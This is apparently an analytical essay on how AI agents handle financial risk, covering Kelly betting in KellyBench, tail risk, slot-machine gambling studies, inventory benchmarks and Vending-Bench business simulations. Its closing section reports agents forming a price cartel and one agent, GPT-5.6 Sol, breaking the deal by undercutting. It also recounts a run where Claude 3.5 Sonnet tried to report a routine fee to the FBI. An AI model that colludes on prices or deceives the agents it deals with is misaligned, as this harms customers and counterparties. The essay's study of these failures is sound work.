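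Runs of the same model give mixed evidence on whether adapting during the season helps. The one Gemini run that retrained its forecasting model daily gained 33.7%, while the other four lost an average of 91%. But Opus's most profitable run made no adjustments during the season, and GPT-5.4's most elaborate system, which tracked four betting rules and switched to whichever had earned the most, produced one of its worst results, a loss of 32.9%. Retraining on new matches and switching to a rule that has recently been lucky are both ways of adapting, but only retraining is easy to defend as prudent.

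The Opus run that bet on Burnley is a better example of prudent change. After losing £28 on the first day, Opus found that its model relied too heavily on how often home teams win, so it built a new one that pulled its estimates towards the bookmakers' odds. The balance fell as low as £135 and finished at £219. In another run, Opus reduced its Kelly fraction from 0.25 to 0.15 after a series of losses.

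### Was it the staking or the forecasts?

Grady and colleagues identify poor forecasts as the fundamental cause of the losses. All five models forecast worse than the market on the bets they placed, and the models with the largest log-loss gaps lost the most. No staking rule could have turned those forecasts into a reliable profit.

The stakes did determine how much a given forecasting error cost. For a bettor who places full Kelly stakes at fair odds, one bet after another,

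log growth per bet = market's log loss − bettor's log loss

GPT-5.4 averaged 115 bets a run with a gap of 0.016. Full Kelly on those forecasts would have lost roughly 84% of the bankroll, even without the bookmaker's margin. For Opus, with 202 bets and the same gap, the loss would have been about 96%. The models actually lost 7.9% and 11.2%, largely because they staked much less. The benefit of smaller stakes is clearest in Opus's best run. Its backtest showed a return of 9,858% because the answers had leaked into the test, but quarter Kelly and a limit of 8% of the bankroll kept the stakes reasonable, and the actual return was 21.5%.

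A more serious limitation is that all 25 runs bet on the same matches from a single, unusual season. It averaged 3.28 goals a match against a historical 2.67, and had 82 draws where 97 would have been typical, so some of the agents' errors on draws probably reflect an odd year. The differences between models are also uncertain. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Opus is not statistically significant (p = 0.209), and even the significant comparisons look stronger than they are because they pool runs that share a fixture list.

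The market may also have been impossible to beat with the data provided. The Premier League is among the most efficient betting markets, and closing odds can reflect line-ups and injuries that the agents had no data on. Grady and colleagues gave two people a week each to build a betting model. A specialist with two years' experience of football modelling gained 5.1%, and an AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. Dixon–Coles, a standard statistical model from the 1990s, lost 15.4%, less than three of the five AI models. The specialist's profit doesn't prove that the market could be beaten, since it came from only 39 bets and the specialist's own probabilities implied a 38% chance of losing money.

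Every agent could still have avoided the larger losses. If an agent can't beat the market, its Kelly stake is zero, and the rules allowed stakes very close to that all season. Betting a penny on every matchday and losing every bet would have cost £1.20, or about 0.5% of the bankroll.

The agents could also discover that they needed it by testing their forecasts against the two decades of past odds in the files. One GPT-5.4 run made about 160 tool calls to build its model before placing a bet. It measured a log loss of 0.974 against the market's 0.971, concluded that it had no advantage, and bet pennies on 60% of the matchdays. The human specialist was similarly strict, keeping fewer than ten of some 260 candidate variables and betting rarely. Most agents tested their strategies less carefully and trusted the profits they found in the backtest.

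### Newer models, same question

More recent models forecast better than those in KellyBench, at least on some markets, so their results help to separate the two skills. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) replayed 94,453 archived forecasts by 18 models on real prediction markets under different staking rules. The table shows five of the models. A positive Brier advantage means the model forecast better than the market. The last two columns are calculated from the differences between rules that the paper reports.

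| Forecaster | Brier advantage | Budget split by size of disagreement | Budget split by edge and odds | Full Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.0076 | +38.9% | +14.6% | −100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29.0% | +12.2% | −100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +26.7% | +11.0% | +1,247% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −0.0059 | +16.8% | +8.2% | −100% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | −0.0056 | +7.3% | +5.3% | −100% |

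Full Kelly betting lost essentially everything for four of the five models, including two that forecast better than the market. GPT-5.6 Sol made a gain, but its 95% interval runs from a near-total loss to a gain of more than 200 million per cent, so the result doesn't support using full Kelly. The same forecasts made money when the researchers spread a fixed budget across the bets. The replay assumed that the agent's orders never moved the price, which probably inflates the profits but can't explain why full Kelly did so much worse than the fixed budget.

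One of the paper's examples shows how a forecast can favor the profitable side of a bet and still be dangerous. A contract costs 50 cents, and an agent thinks it has a 90% chance of paying $1, but the true chance is 60%. Buying one contract earns an average of 10 cents. But the agent's estimate gives a Kelly stake of 80% of its balance, and betting that much shrinks its typical balance by about a quarter with each bet. A quarter of that stake would be 20% of the balance, which in this example happens to be the correct Kelly stake for the true 60% chance.

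A better Brier score than the market's doesn't make full Kelly safe. In another example from Gu and colleagues, an agent gives three outcomes chances of 64%, 32% and 4%. The market gives them 80%, 10% and 10%, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. Both forecasts are very poor, but the agent's has a slightly better Brier score. A full-Kelly bettor using the agent's forecast still loses 28% of its money on average, because it bets so little on the third outcome. Log loss penalizes that error much more heavily and correctly ranks the agent below the market.

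*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) found that all six models it tested went bankrupt more often when they could bet any amount from $5 to $100 than when every bet was $10. When they could choose, they raised the share of their balance that they bet by 58% after a single loss, compared with 10% under fixed betting, where the share rises only because the balance has shrunk. They also raised it by 28% after a win. A Kelly bettor would change the share only if the odds or its estimate of them had changed. The higher limit alone could have caused some of the bankruptcies, but it doesn't explain why the models bet more after losing.

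The closest recent counterpart to KellyBench is *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), which asked four AI assistants to forecast all 104 matches before they were played and stake up to $100 of virtual money on each. All four agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market.

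| Assistant | Bets | Average stake | Profit or loss | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $61 | +$650 | +10.3% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $27 | +$118 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | +$322 | +3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | −$275 | −18.1% |

Claude bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time, usually on draws and underdogs, and staked more when it was less confident. Ding and colleagues regard this as poor discipline and describe Grok's stakes as Kelly-like because they rose with its confidence (correlation 0.85). But a Kelly stake depends on the bettor's edge over the odds, so a team with an 80% chance of winning is not worth backing if the odds already imply 80%. The correlation between Grok's stakes and the edge it claimed was only 0.13. Grok mostly put more money on stronger favourites, in a tournament where favourites won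 more often than their odds implied. Staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the four agents made.

The returns are also noisy. With equal stakes, the standard error would be about 14 percentage points for Claude and 8 for Grok, so neither return is clearly different from zero. The contest also could not show whether any of these models would avoid ruin, because Ding and colleagues limited the stake on each match and offered the same $100 again for the next one, regardless of earlier losses.

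## Rare large losses

Tail risk is the risk of rare but very large losses. An agent can take on a lot of tail risk and still look careful, because its record shows only small, regular gains until a large loss occurs.

A common way to take on tail risk is to sell options, which give the buyer the right to trade at a price fixed in advance. Selling options that pay out in a crash is like selling insurance, since the seller collects a small fee in most months and owes a large sum in a crash.

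### Why the average looks good

Suppose a strategy of this kind gains 3% in an ordinary month, but every month carries a 2% chance of a crash in which it loses 90%. Its average return is

0.98 × 3% − 0.02 × 90% = 1.14% a month

A steady alternative gains exactly 1% every month, so the average favours the risky strategy. But the risky strategy's expected log growth is 0.98 ln(1.03) + 0.02 ln(0.1), or about −0.017 a month, which means that a typical account shrinks. After ten years, an opening balance of $10,000 would have become:

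| | Steady strategy | Risky strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Average balance | $33,000 | $39,000 |
| Median balance | $33,000 | $3,300 |
| Chance of ending below $10,000 | 0% | 69% |

Short tests favour the risky strategy even more. A one-year test has a 78% chance of containing no crash, and the account then gains 43% with no drawdown. A 17-day contest like Alpha Arena would contain no crash about 99% of the time.

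*Agentic Trading* describes two standard measures of tail risk. Value-at-risk is the loss that an account should exceed only in a stated share of periods, and conditional value-at-risk is the average loss beyond that point. At the usual 95% level, the risky strategy's value-at-risk shows no loss, because crashes happen in only 2% of months. The conditional measure, averaged over the worst 5% of months, shows a loss of 34%. The conditional measure is much more informative here, but only to someone who already knows the 2% crash rate, which no one can learn from a record without a crash.

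### Disasters that tests miss

If 5% of an agent's runs end in disaster, five runs will miss it 77% of the time (0.95⁵). After n runs without a disaster, the highest disaster rate q that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Chance of missing a 5% disaster rate | Highest compatible disaster rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
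| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |

KellyBench and Vending-Bench 2 run each model five times. If none of the five runs ends in a large loss, the true rate of such losses could still be as high as about 45%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% at the same confidence takes 59 runs without a large loss. One KellyBench run with GPT-5.4 cost $2,000, so 59 runs would cost $118,000.

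These figures also assume that the runs are independent, but all 25 KellyBench runs, six of which ended in ruin, bet on the same football season. Repeated runs through one calm year also can't show what an agent would do in a crash. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports that treating trades opened on the same day as independent made its intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the study's 6,400 positions held about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

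Testing agents one at a time also misses losses that they cause together. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated a market in which an outside shock lowered the price by 9.2%, and 400 agents running on DeepSeek deepened the fall to 12.9%. Even when 200 agents were spread across three models, the market crashed after a headline in 92% of runs.

### Agents that buy protection

When they can choose, language-model agents seem to buy options more than they sell them. In *LiveOption*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight models trade options on 2025 market data. One task covered 102 sessions of trading in options that expired the same day. Every model lost money to time decay, the fall in an option's value as it nears expiry, which hurts those who hold the option.

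In this task the agent loses a little in most sessions and occasionally wins a lot, which is the reverse of selling insurance. Across this task and another based on company earnings, Luo and colleagues counted 38 extreme gains and 5 extreme losses. GPT-OSS-120B gained an average of 0.14% per same-day session, but its median session lost 3.20%. The average is again misleading, this time because it doesn't show how often the agent loses.

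In a separate task, the agents held shares and could buy options to protect them. Compared with simply holding the shares, GPT-5.6 Terra reduced its maximum drawdown by 9.2 percentage points but gave up 13.7 points of return, both the largest figures among the eight models. A leaderboard ordered by return would rank this most protective model last. Whether the protection was worth its price depends on how much the owner could afford to lose. One year of results on five assets can't establish a general difference between the models.

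The researchers also tested three of the models without access to their own portfolios. In the same-day task, the average maximum drawdown rose from 4.4% to 12.4%. The average return also rose by 2.4 points, so anyone choosing by average return would have picked the version with nearly three times the drawdown. The median return fell for all three models, and neither change in return was statistically significant.

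### Leverage that ignores volatility

Leverage turns moderate price moves into large losses. At 5× leverage, a 20% move against a position wipes out the money the trader put up, and the exchange normally closes (liquidates) the position shortly before that point.

A careful trader would use less leverage on assets whose prices swing more. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* found no such adjustment in 6,400 cryptocurrency positions that agents closed in June and July 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. The study sorted the positions into six groups by recent volatility, and median leverage was 5× in every group. At that leverage, a 20% move against a position wipes out the money backing it. A move of that size is about 13 times the typical daily move in the calmest group, but 2.3 times in the most volatile. The liquidation rate was 0.7% in the calmest group and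 4.3% in the most volatile.

Liquidations ended 3.2% of positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses. They would probably have been more common on a real exchange, because the simulator closed losing positions later than the exchange would have.

The models weren't wholly responsible for these losses, because users set a risk level that strongly influenced leverage. Agents told to follow price trends and trade as often as possible held 11% of the positions but suffered 62% of the liquidations.

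Most of the agents ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, so the study also replayed 416 of the recorded situations with three leading models, including Claude Fable 5. The quality of their decisions was statistically indistinguishable, although Claude was much more consistent. It changed its choice between repeats in 35% of situations, compared with 90% to 95% for the two Qwen models. The replay covered only seven days, too few to test how the models handle rare losses.

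### Slot machines

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* tested six models on a slot machine game. Each model started with $100 and could bet or stop. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so every dollar bet lost 10 cents on average, and the models should have refused to play. Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed $10 stake and 1,600 in which it chose its own stake.

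| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $10 stake | Bankrupt, own choice of stake |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% |

A follow-up with three of the models gave both groups the same maximum bet, to separate the effect of choosing the amount from the effect of a higher limit. One group had to bet the maximum every round, while the other could bet any amount up to it. The group with a choice still went bankrupt more often at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points on average. With a $70 maximum, Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt in 62% of games when it had a choice and 20% when it didn't, even though its average bet was smaller when it had a choice ($48 against $65).

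Another experiment gave Llama more freedom in stages:

| Rule | Bankrupt | Average stake | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% | $68 | 1.0 |
| Model picks one stake, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | $37 | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new stake every round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 15.9 |
| Same, with the maximum raised to $100 | 80% | $31 | 15.1 |

The paper attributes the jump to loss-chasing, because the third rule lets the model choose a new stake after a loss. At least part of the jump has a simpler explanation. After losing $70 of its $100, a model with a fixed stake can continue only by betting everything it has left, so it usually stops. A model that can lower its stake keeps playing, and playing a losing machine for long usually ends in bankruptcy. In both accounts, the model's failure to stop matters more than the size of its bets.

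These results show no sign that stronger models were safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, among the newest of the six, went bankrupt far more often than the small Gemma 2 9B. However, all six models date from 2024 or 2025 and none was a flagship, so the leading models of 2026 may have different bankruptcy rates. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) found that gambling increased from GPT-4 to GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, but those models are also old, and gambling more often isn't a mistake when the odds are good.

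### Ignorance or indifference

An agent that ruins an account may not have known about the danger, or it may have known and given it no weight. Better information can correct only the first problem, and the second may follow directly from the agent's instructions. An agent told only to maximise expected profit should prefer the risky strategy described at the start of this section to the steady one, even if it knows the exact chance of a crash. The owner would have to change the objective or limit the losses to change that choice.

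The slot-machine bankruptcies were a different kind of failure, because an agent that maximised expected profit would never have placed a bet. Stating both the payout and the chance of winning lowered bankruptcy rates only slightly, by about 5 to 8 percentage points among prompts with the same number of added elements.

Prompts helped much more when they explained that the game lost money on average and that stopping immediately was best. In a version with a $70 maximum, these prompts cut bankruptcies from 32% to 2% of games for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15% to zero for Gemma, which suggests that these two models had failed to work out the odds or act on them. Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of games, down from 82%, and neither ignorance nor a desire for profit explains why it kept playing.

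A second game tested how the objective affected the models' choices. They could leave or choose among three gambles that lose money on average, and the safest and riskiest had the same expected loss. Telling the models to maximise their reward left the bankruptcy rate at about 19%. Asking them to set their own target balance raised it to about 36% and led them to choose the riskiest gamble more often. A target can make a risky gamble with a large payout attractive because smaller wins won't reach it. The models also often raised their targets during play, so the targets didn't work as stopping points.

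There is some evidence that the cryptocurrency agents were indifferent to the risk of liquidation. In 45% of decisions to open a position, the agent stated how far the price could move before liquidation, but it chose the same leverage as agents that did not. Positions with such a statement were liquidated 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for those without one. These agents had the relevant number and did not act on it, although they may have been following their users' settings.

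Asking an agent about its attitude to risk may not show how much risk it will take either. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's own risk ratings did not reliably match the size of its bets in a simulated casino.

### Lottery choices by newer models

Lottery questions state the odds, so ignorance of the odds can't explain a model's choices. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave such questions to 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026. When the prize was $10, models often treated the question as arithmetic and chose the option with the higher expected value. Clear differences between models appeared only with prizes of $1,000 or more.

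One question was a choice between a 1% chance of $10 million and a guaranteed $30,000. Grok 4.20 took the gamble, which has an expected value of $100,000. Claude Opus 5 took the $30,000 because the gamble could not be repeated often enough for the average to matter. Most households would be wise to take the $30,000, but a large fund that makes many such bets could reasonably gamble.

In a sample that included models from 2026, those with higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index made more consistent choices about risk. This is direct evidence that benchmark strength predicts consistency, which is one part of sound judgment.

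Fish and colleagues also asked the models for advice on 508 dilemmas that people had written about their own lives, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. A model's lottery choices did not predict how risky its advice was, but its answers to a questionnaire about activities such as skydiving did. Lottery choices may not predict how a model would manage an account either.

Other studies find that models are cautious on average. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments and found that all were risk averse, though the degree varied by developer. Reordering the options or adding a clearly worse third option could change the strength of a model's preference. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) tested two models and found both more risk averse than people, though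 the choices of the reasoning model, o1-mini, were closer to human ones.

Buchanan and Foster described each investment only by its expected return and standard deviation, which can hide the risk of a rare, large loss. The risky strategy in the earlier example can lose 90% in a month, and its monthly standard deviation is 13%. An investment that often gains or loses about 13% could have the same average and standard deviation with no risk of a 90% loss. An agent that is averse to volatility may therefore accept a large risk of rare, severe losses.

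### Stock and the newsvendor rule

A manager ordering stock faces a similar problem, because the best order depends on more than average demand. The standard model is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders once, before knowing demand, and can't keep leftovers. Let Cᵤ be the cost of being one unit short and Cₒ the cost of having one unit too many. The best order is the quantity that covers demand with probability

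critical ratio = Cᵤ / (Cᵤ + Cₒ)

Suppose a shop buys an item for $3 and sells it for $12, and demand is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 300 units. Each missed sale costs $9 in lost profit, and each leftover costs $3. The critical ratio is 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75, so the shop should order 75% of 300, or 225 units. Expected profit from an order of q units is 9q − q²/50, which is about $1,013 for 225 units and $900 for 150 units, the average demand.

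That mistake costs 11% of the profit, but it is much worse when shortages are expensive. If each missing unit cost $57, the critical ratio would be 0.95 and the best order would be 285 units. Ordering 150 instead would raise the expected cost of shortages and leftovers from about $428 to $2,250.

People tend to order too close to average demand. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, measured this tendency in five models with an anchor factor α:

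order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand)

An agent with α = 0 orders the best quantity, and one with α = 1 orders average demand. The middle columns of the table apply each model's factor to the shop example. The last two columns come from a longer task in which unsold stock carried over and deliveries arrived at uncertain times.

| Model | Anchor factor | Order in the example | Expected profit | Average cost, longer task | Periods out of stock |
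|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 225 | $1,013 | 542 | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.405 | 195 | $994 | 332 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.7 | 173 | $957 | 649 | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 150 | $900 | 1,090 | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.375 | 122 | $800 | 794 | 54% |

GPT-4.1 had the lowest cost in the longer task, and Flash-Lite, the small model that solved the one-off textbook problem perfectly, had the second lowest. But Flash-Lite did worst in a simulated supply chain of four firms, where swings in its orders grew at least 19-fold from one level to the next. Skill at the textbook problem was therefore a poor predictor of how well a model managed a whole supply chain. A prompt that encouraged more careful reflection reduced Qwen's anchor factor from 0.7 to 0.255, so part of its bias came from how it approached the problem.

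In *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025), GPT-4o ordered almost optimally, while GPT-4 made larger errors. Liu, Chen and Zhong call this a "paradox of intelligence", but it is hardly a paradox, because GPT-4o was the newer model and generally scored at least as well on benchmarks. GPT-4o's near-optimal orders also conflict with the results of AIM-Bench, where the same model family ordered average demand. Differences in the model version or the prompt may matter more here than general ability. Biases persisted even when the researchers supplied the formula for the best order, which suggests that not knowing the formula was not the main cause.

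All of these models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones can design good rules for ordering stock. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) describes a rule that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for a business that loses any sale it can't fill immediately. The rule accounts for both the average future stock level and how uncertain that level is. Adding the uncertainty term to an established rule lowered costs in all 19 settings tested, by 0.45% on average.

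Applying a rule in daily operations also requires judging when to depart from it. In one example from *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a formula set the order at zero because it counted a lost shipment as still on its way. A Gemini agent identified the error and ordered 210 units. In another example, a model treated ordinary variation as a lasting change in demand, but later sales stayed close to their old average.

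## A simulated year in business: budgets, stock and suppliers

Besides ordering the right quantity, a shop owner has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, pay fees and answer complaints, and a mistake in any of these leaves less money for the next order. Several benchmarks now have an agent do all of this, often for a simulated year.

### The first vending machine

In the original Vending-Bench (2025), Backlund and Petersson found that every model failed in some runs, including the models that usually made a profit. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot what they had ordered, or went off on long tangents from which they rarely recovered.

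In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived before it had. It couldn't fill the machine and decided to close the business, when it only needed to wait for the delivery. The account was still charged the $2 daily fee, which the model tried to report to the FBI as a cybercrime.

One person who played the same game finished with $844, well below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average of about $2,218, though a single attempt is weak evidence of what people can do. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the breakdowns and when a model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so a shortage of memory doesn't explain them.

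### How Vending-Bench 2 works

Vending-Bench 2 keeps the machine but makes the business around it harder. The agent starts with $500 and repeats the same cycle for a simulated year:

1. It finds wholesalers and emails them to ask about products and prices. Some of them overcharge and some are frauds.
2. It negotiates a price and sends the money.
3. It waits for the delivery, which may come late or never.
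4. It fills the machine and sets the prices.
5. Customers buy or don't, and some later demand refunds, which the agent can pay or ignore.
6. A daily fee leaves the account whether or not anything sells.

At the original test's rate of $2 a day, the fee would total $730 over the year. An agent that sold nothing would run out of money in about eight months.

According to the Japanese site TechFeed, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). No model can process that much text at once, so the harness periodically condenses older messages, and the agent has to write down anything it will need later.

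The score is the bank balance on the last day, averaged over five runs. Stock left in the machine counts for nothing.

Balances have risen considerably. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Claude Opus 4.6 beat its rivals by a wide margin in early 2026, and Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,181.87 in July. But Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. The record is equivalent to a profit of about $29 a day, compared with $171 for the estimated strategy.

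The designers calculated the $63,000, and no one has reached that balance, so the best model's 18% of it is a rough guide. In *MerchantBench*, which tested eight models in 48 runs, the best configuration also fell far short of the reference, finishing with 27.3% of the human net assets. Six runs per model are too few to rule out rare disasters. *YC-Bench* extends this kind of test to running a startup and covers 12 models.

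### Why early mistakes cost more

In a business, the cost of a mistake depends on when it happens. Suppose an agent starts with $500, earns 10% a week on the money it puts into stock, and can usefully invest at most $1,000 at a time. Ignoring fees, it would have about $5,470 after a year.

If a fraudulent supplier takes $300 in the first week, the agent has $200 left to build on. It reaches the $1,000 limit after 17 weeks instead of eight and finishes the year with about $4,510, which is about $960 less than it would have had without the fraud. If the same fraud happens in the last month, when the agent already has more cash than it can use, the agent loses exactly $300.

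Bookkeeping errors carry forward in the same way. An agent that enters a $300 bill twice in January will underestimate its cash by $300 until someone finds the error, and it may order too little stock in the meantime. If each month's accounts have a 5% chance of containing an error that nobody catches, the chance that the books are still correct after 12 months is 54%.

### Coding strength and business results in one family

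The table lists four Claude models in order of release. Comparing models from a single developer removes some of the differences that complicate comparisons between developers. SWE-bench Pro and Frontier-Bench are coding tests, and Toolathlon tests agents on 108 tasks that involve office software and other tools.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Frontier-Bench v0.1 | Toolathlon | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
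| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | – | 59.3% | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 18.7% | 59.9% | $5,787 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 33.7% | 61.7% | $5,680 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 43.3% | – | $11,182 |

The software company Vellum collected the SWE-bench Pro scores from Anthropic's published results and gives the Frontier-Bench scores in a second post. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 gives the Toolathlon scores and the balances of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The balance for Opus 4.7 comes from *Opus 4.7 Part 2* by the blogger thezvi.

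Coding ability rose with every release, but the vending balance fell by almost half between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, stayed at that level for Fable 5, and recovered with Opus 5. Fable 5 set records on a wide range of benchmarks, including coding, in June 2026, yet Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model did worse than Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for that gap. If each average comes from five runs and both models' results vary equally, a difference is significant at the usual 5% level only when it exceeds

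2.31 × σ × √(2/5) ≈ 1.46σ

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 is $5,257, so σ would have to be above $3,600 for the gap to lose its significance. The comparison also favours Fable 5, since Anthropic reports the best of its results across the effort levels.

The evidence for the other differences is much weaker. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are $107 apart, which would be significant only if the standard deviation between runs (σ) were below about $73. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7 by $245, which would require one below $168. Such small variation seems unlikely, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run in the original Vending-Bench was more than $1,700 below its average. Opus 5's record therefore doesn't show that it runs the business better than Opus 4.7.

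For the first three models in the table, the order by coding ability is the exact reverse of the order by balance (ρ = −1), which would happen by chance one time in six. Adding Opus 5, which came first on both, raises ρ to 0.2. Four models are too few to establish whether coding and business skill go together in general, but in this simulation, a buyer who upgraded from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 for its better coding would have ended up with a lower balance.

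For Opus 5, benchmark strength was a good guide to performance in the simulated business. At its release, it led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*), and it later led Vending-Bench 2 as well.

### Finance on paper

Perhaps coding is simply the wrong test, and an exam in finance or office work would have predicted the vending results better. It would not have done so for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card compares the two on several such tests, some of which outside companies ran:

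| Test | Work involved | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent v2 | Research in company filings | 56.3% | 53.9% |
| OfficeQA Pro | Calculations from US Treasury documents | 57.9% | 48.1% |
| AutomationBench | Complete office workflows under company policies | 17.4% | 15.5% |
| Real-World Finance v2 | Building and auditing financial models | Preferred in 74% of comparisons | Preferred in 26% |
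| Vending-Bench 2 | Running the business | $5,680 | $5,787 |

Fable 5 won all four paper exercises but did no better with the machine. Opus 4.8 itself judged the Real-World Finance comparisons, so a bias towards its own work can't explain why it preferred Fable 5's.

In the paper exercises, the agent receives a defined task and the documents it needs, and each task starts afresh. The documents contain no offers of worthless memberships. In a simulated year in business, the agent must also notice which task needs doing and deal with the results of the previous one.

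On Toolathlon, Fable 5 completed 61.7% of the tasks on an average attempt. If its failures were random, it would have solved only about 23% of the tasks on all three attempts (0.617³), but Anthropic reports 55.6%. The model therefore tends to succeed or fail at the same tasks every time. If that carries over to business, an agent that fails to spot fraudulent suppliers will keep paying them rather than make the mistake only once.

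### Why Opus 4.8 slipped

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares the model's runs with those of Opus 4.7 and finds faults in Opus 4.8 that the company associates with much weaker models.

The most expensive mistake was trusting fraudulent wholesalers. Opus 4.8 sent them roughly thirty times as much money. In one run it paid a supplier more than $9,000 for a "membership", over one and a half times its average final balance.

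Opus 4.8 also haggled badly, and Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price it accepted. On a drink that sells for $2.15, paying 75 cents instead of $1.50 raises the profit from 65 cents to $1.40, so an agent that negotiates well can earn twice as much from the same number of customers.

Opus 4.8 often left the machine mostly empty, even though it was still charged the daily fee. When it competed with other agents for customers who nearly always chose the cheapest option, it charged much more for a Coke than its rivals did. It refused to lower the price after sales stopped, and wrote about "premium positioning" in its reasoning. It rewrote its strategy document about 100 times per run and kept around a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization.

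Lowering its reasoning effort helped considerably, but not enough to match Opus 4.7. Fable 5's results stayed in the same range at every effort setting, so its weakness probably has a different cause.

A change in training likely caused much of the drop in Opus 4.8's score. Opus 4.7's training included a component on business skills and robustness against hostile agents, which Anthropic left out for Opus 4.8 because it had found that the component contributed to misbehaviour. A post on X, listed by Backlist, says that Opus 4.8's system card explains the lower score and that robustness against hostile agents was one of the model's weaknesses.

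This result bears on the two explanations of general ability that Epoch AI distinguished. If one deep ability drove performance everywhere, a model that had become better at coding should also have become better at spotting a bad supplier. Instead, its coding improved while its business results fell, which is what we would expect if models become good at what their developers train them to do. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since Anthropic changed other things between the two models, but it is a reason not to assume that better programming will bring prudence with money.

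### Rivals at the same location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and transfer money. Each knows that the others are AI agents but sees only human pseudonyms, so it can't tell which model it is dealing with.

Coding scores were poor predictors of the winners here too. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, below Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but beat both in the Arena. Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

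News reports differ on whether Opus 5's $11,182 comes from the Arena or from the solo test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both give it as an Arena result. TechFeed gives it as the five-run average in the solo test, and lists balances for the Arena round of 24 July of about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

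Opus 5 almost certainly set its record balance in the solo test. TechRepublic's own story says that GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena, but Opus 5 would have won if it had finished there with the highest balance. The difference matters because the same stories credit the record partly to broken agreements with rivals, and a solo agent has no rivals to make agreements with.

### The price floor

At the start of the July round, all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a cartel in which nobody would sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and it almost immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that the blogger Reece (2026) quotes.

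A simplified version of the market shows why a seller might undercut the agreed price. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If three sellers all charge the agreed price, they split the sales equally and each earns 100 × $0.65 = $65 a day. A seller that undercuts the others by a cent makes all the sales and earns 300 × $0.64 = $192 a day.

The advantage disappears once the others respond. If they start a price war that wipes out everyone's profit, the undercutter earns only $192, less than the $195 it would have made in three days at the agreed price. Cheating therefore pays only if the rivals react slowly or mildly, or if the year is nearly over.

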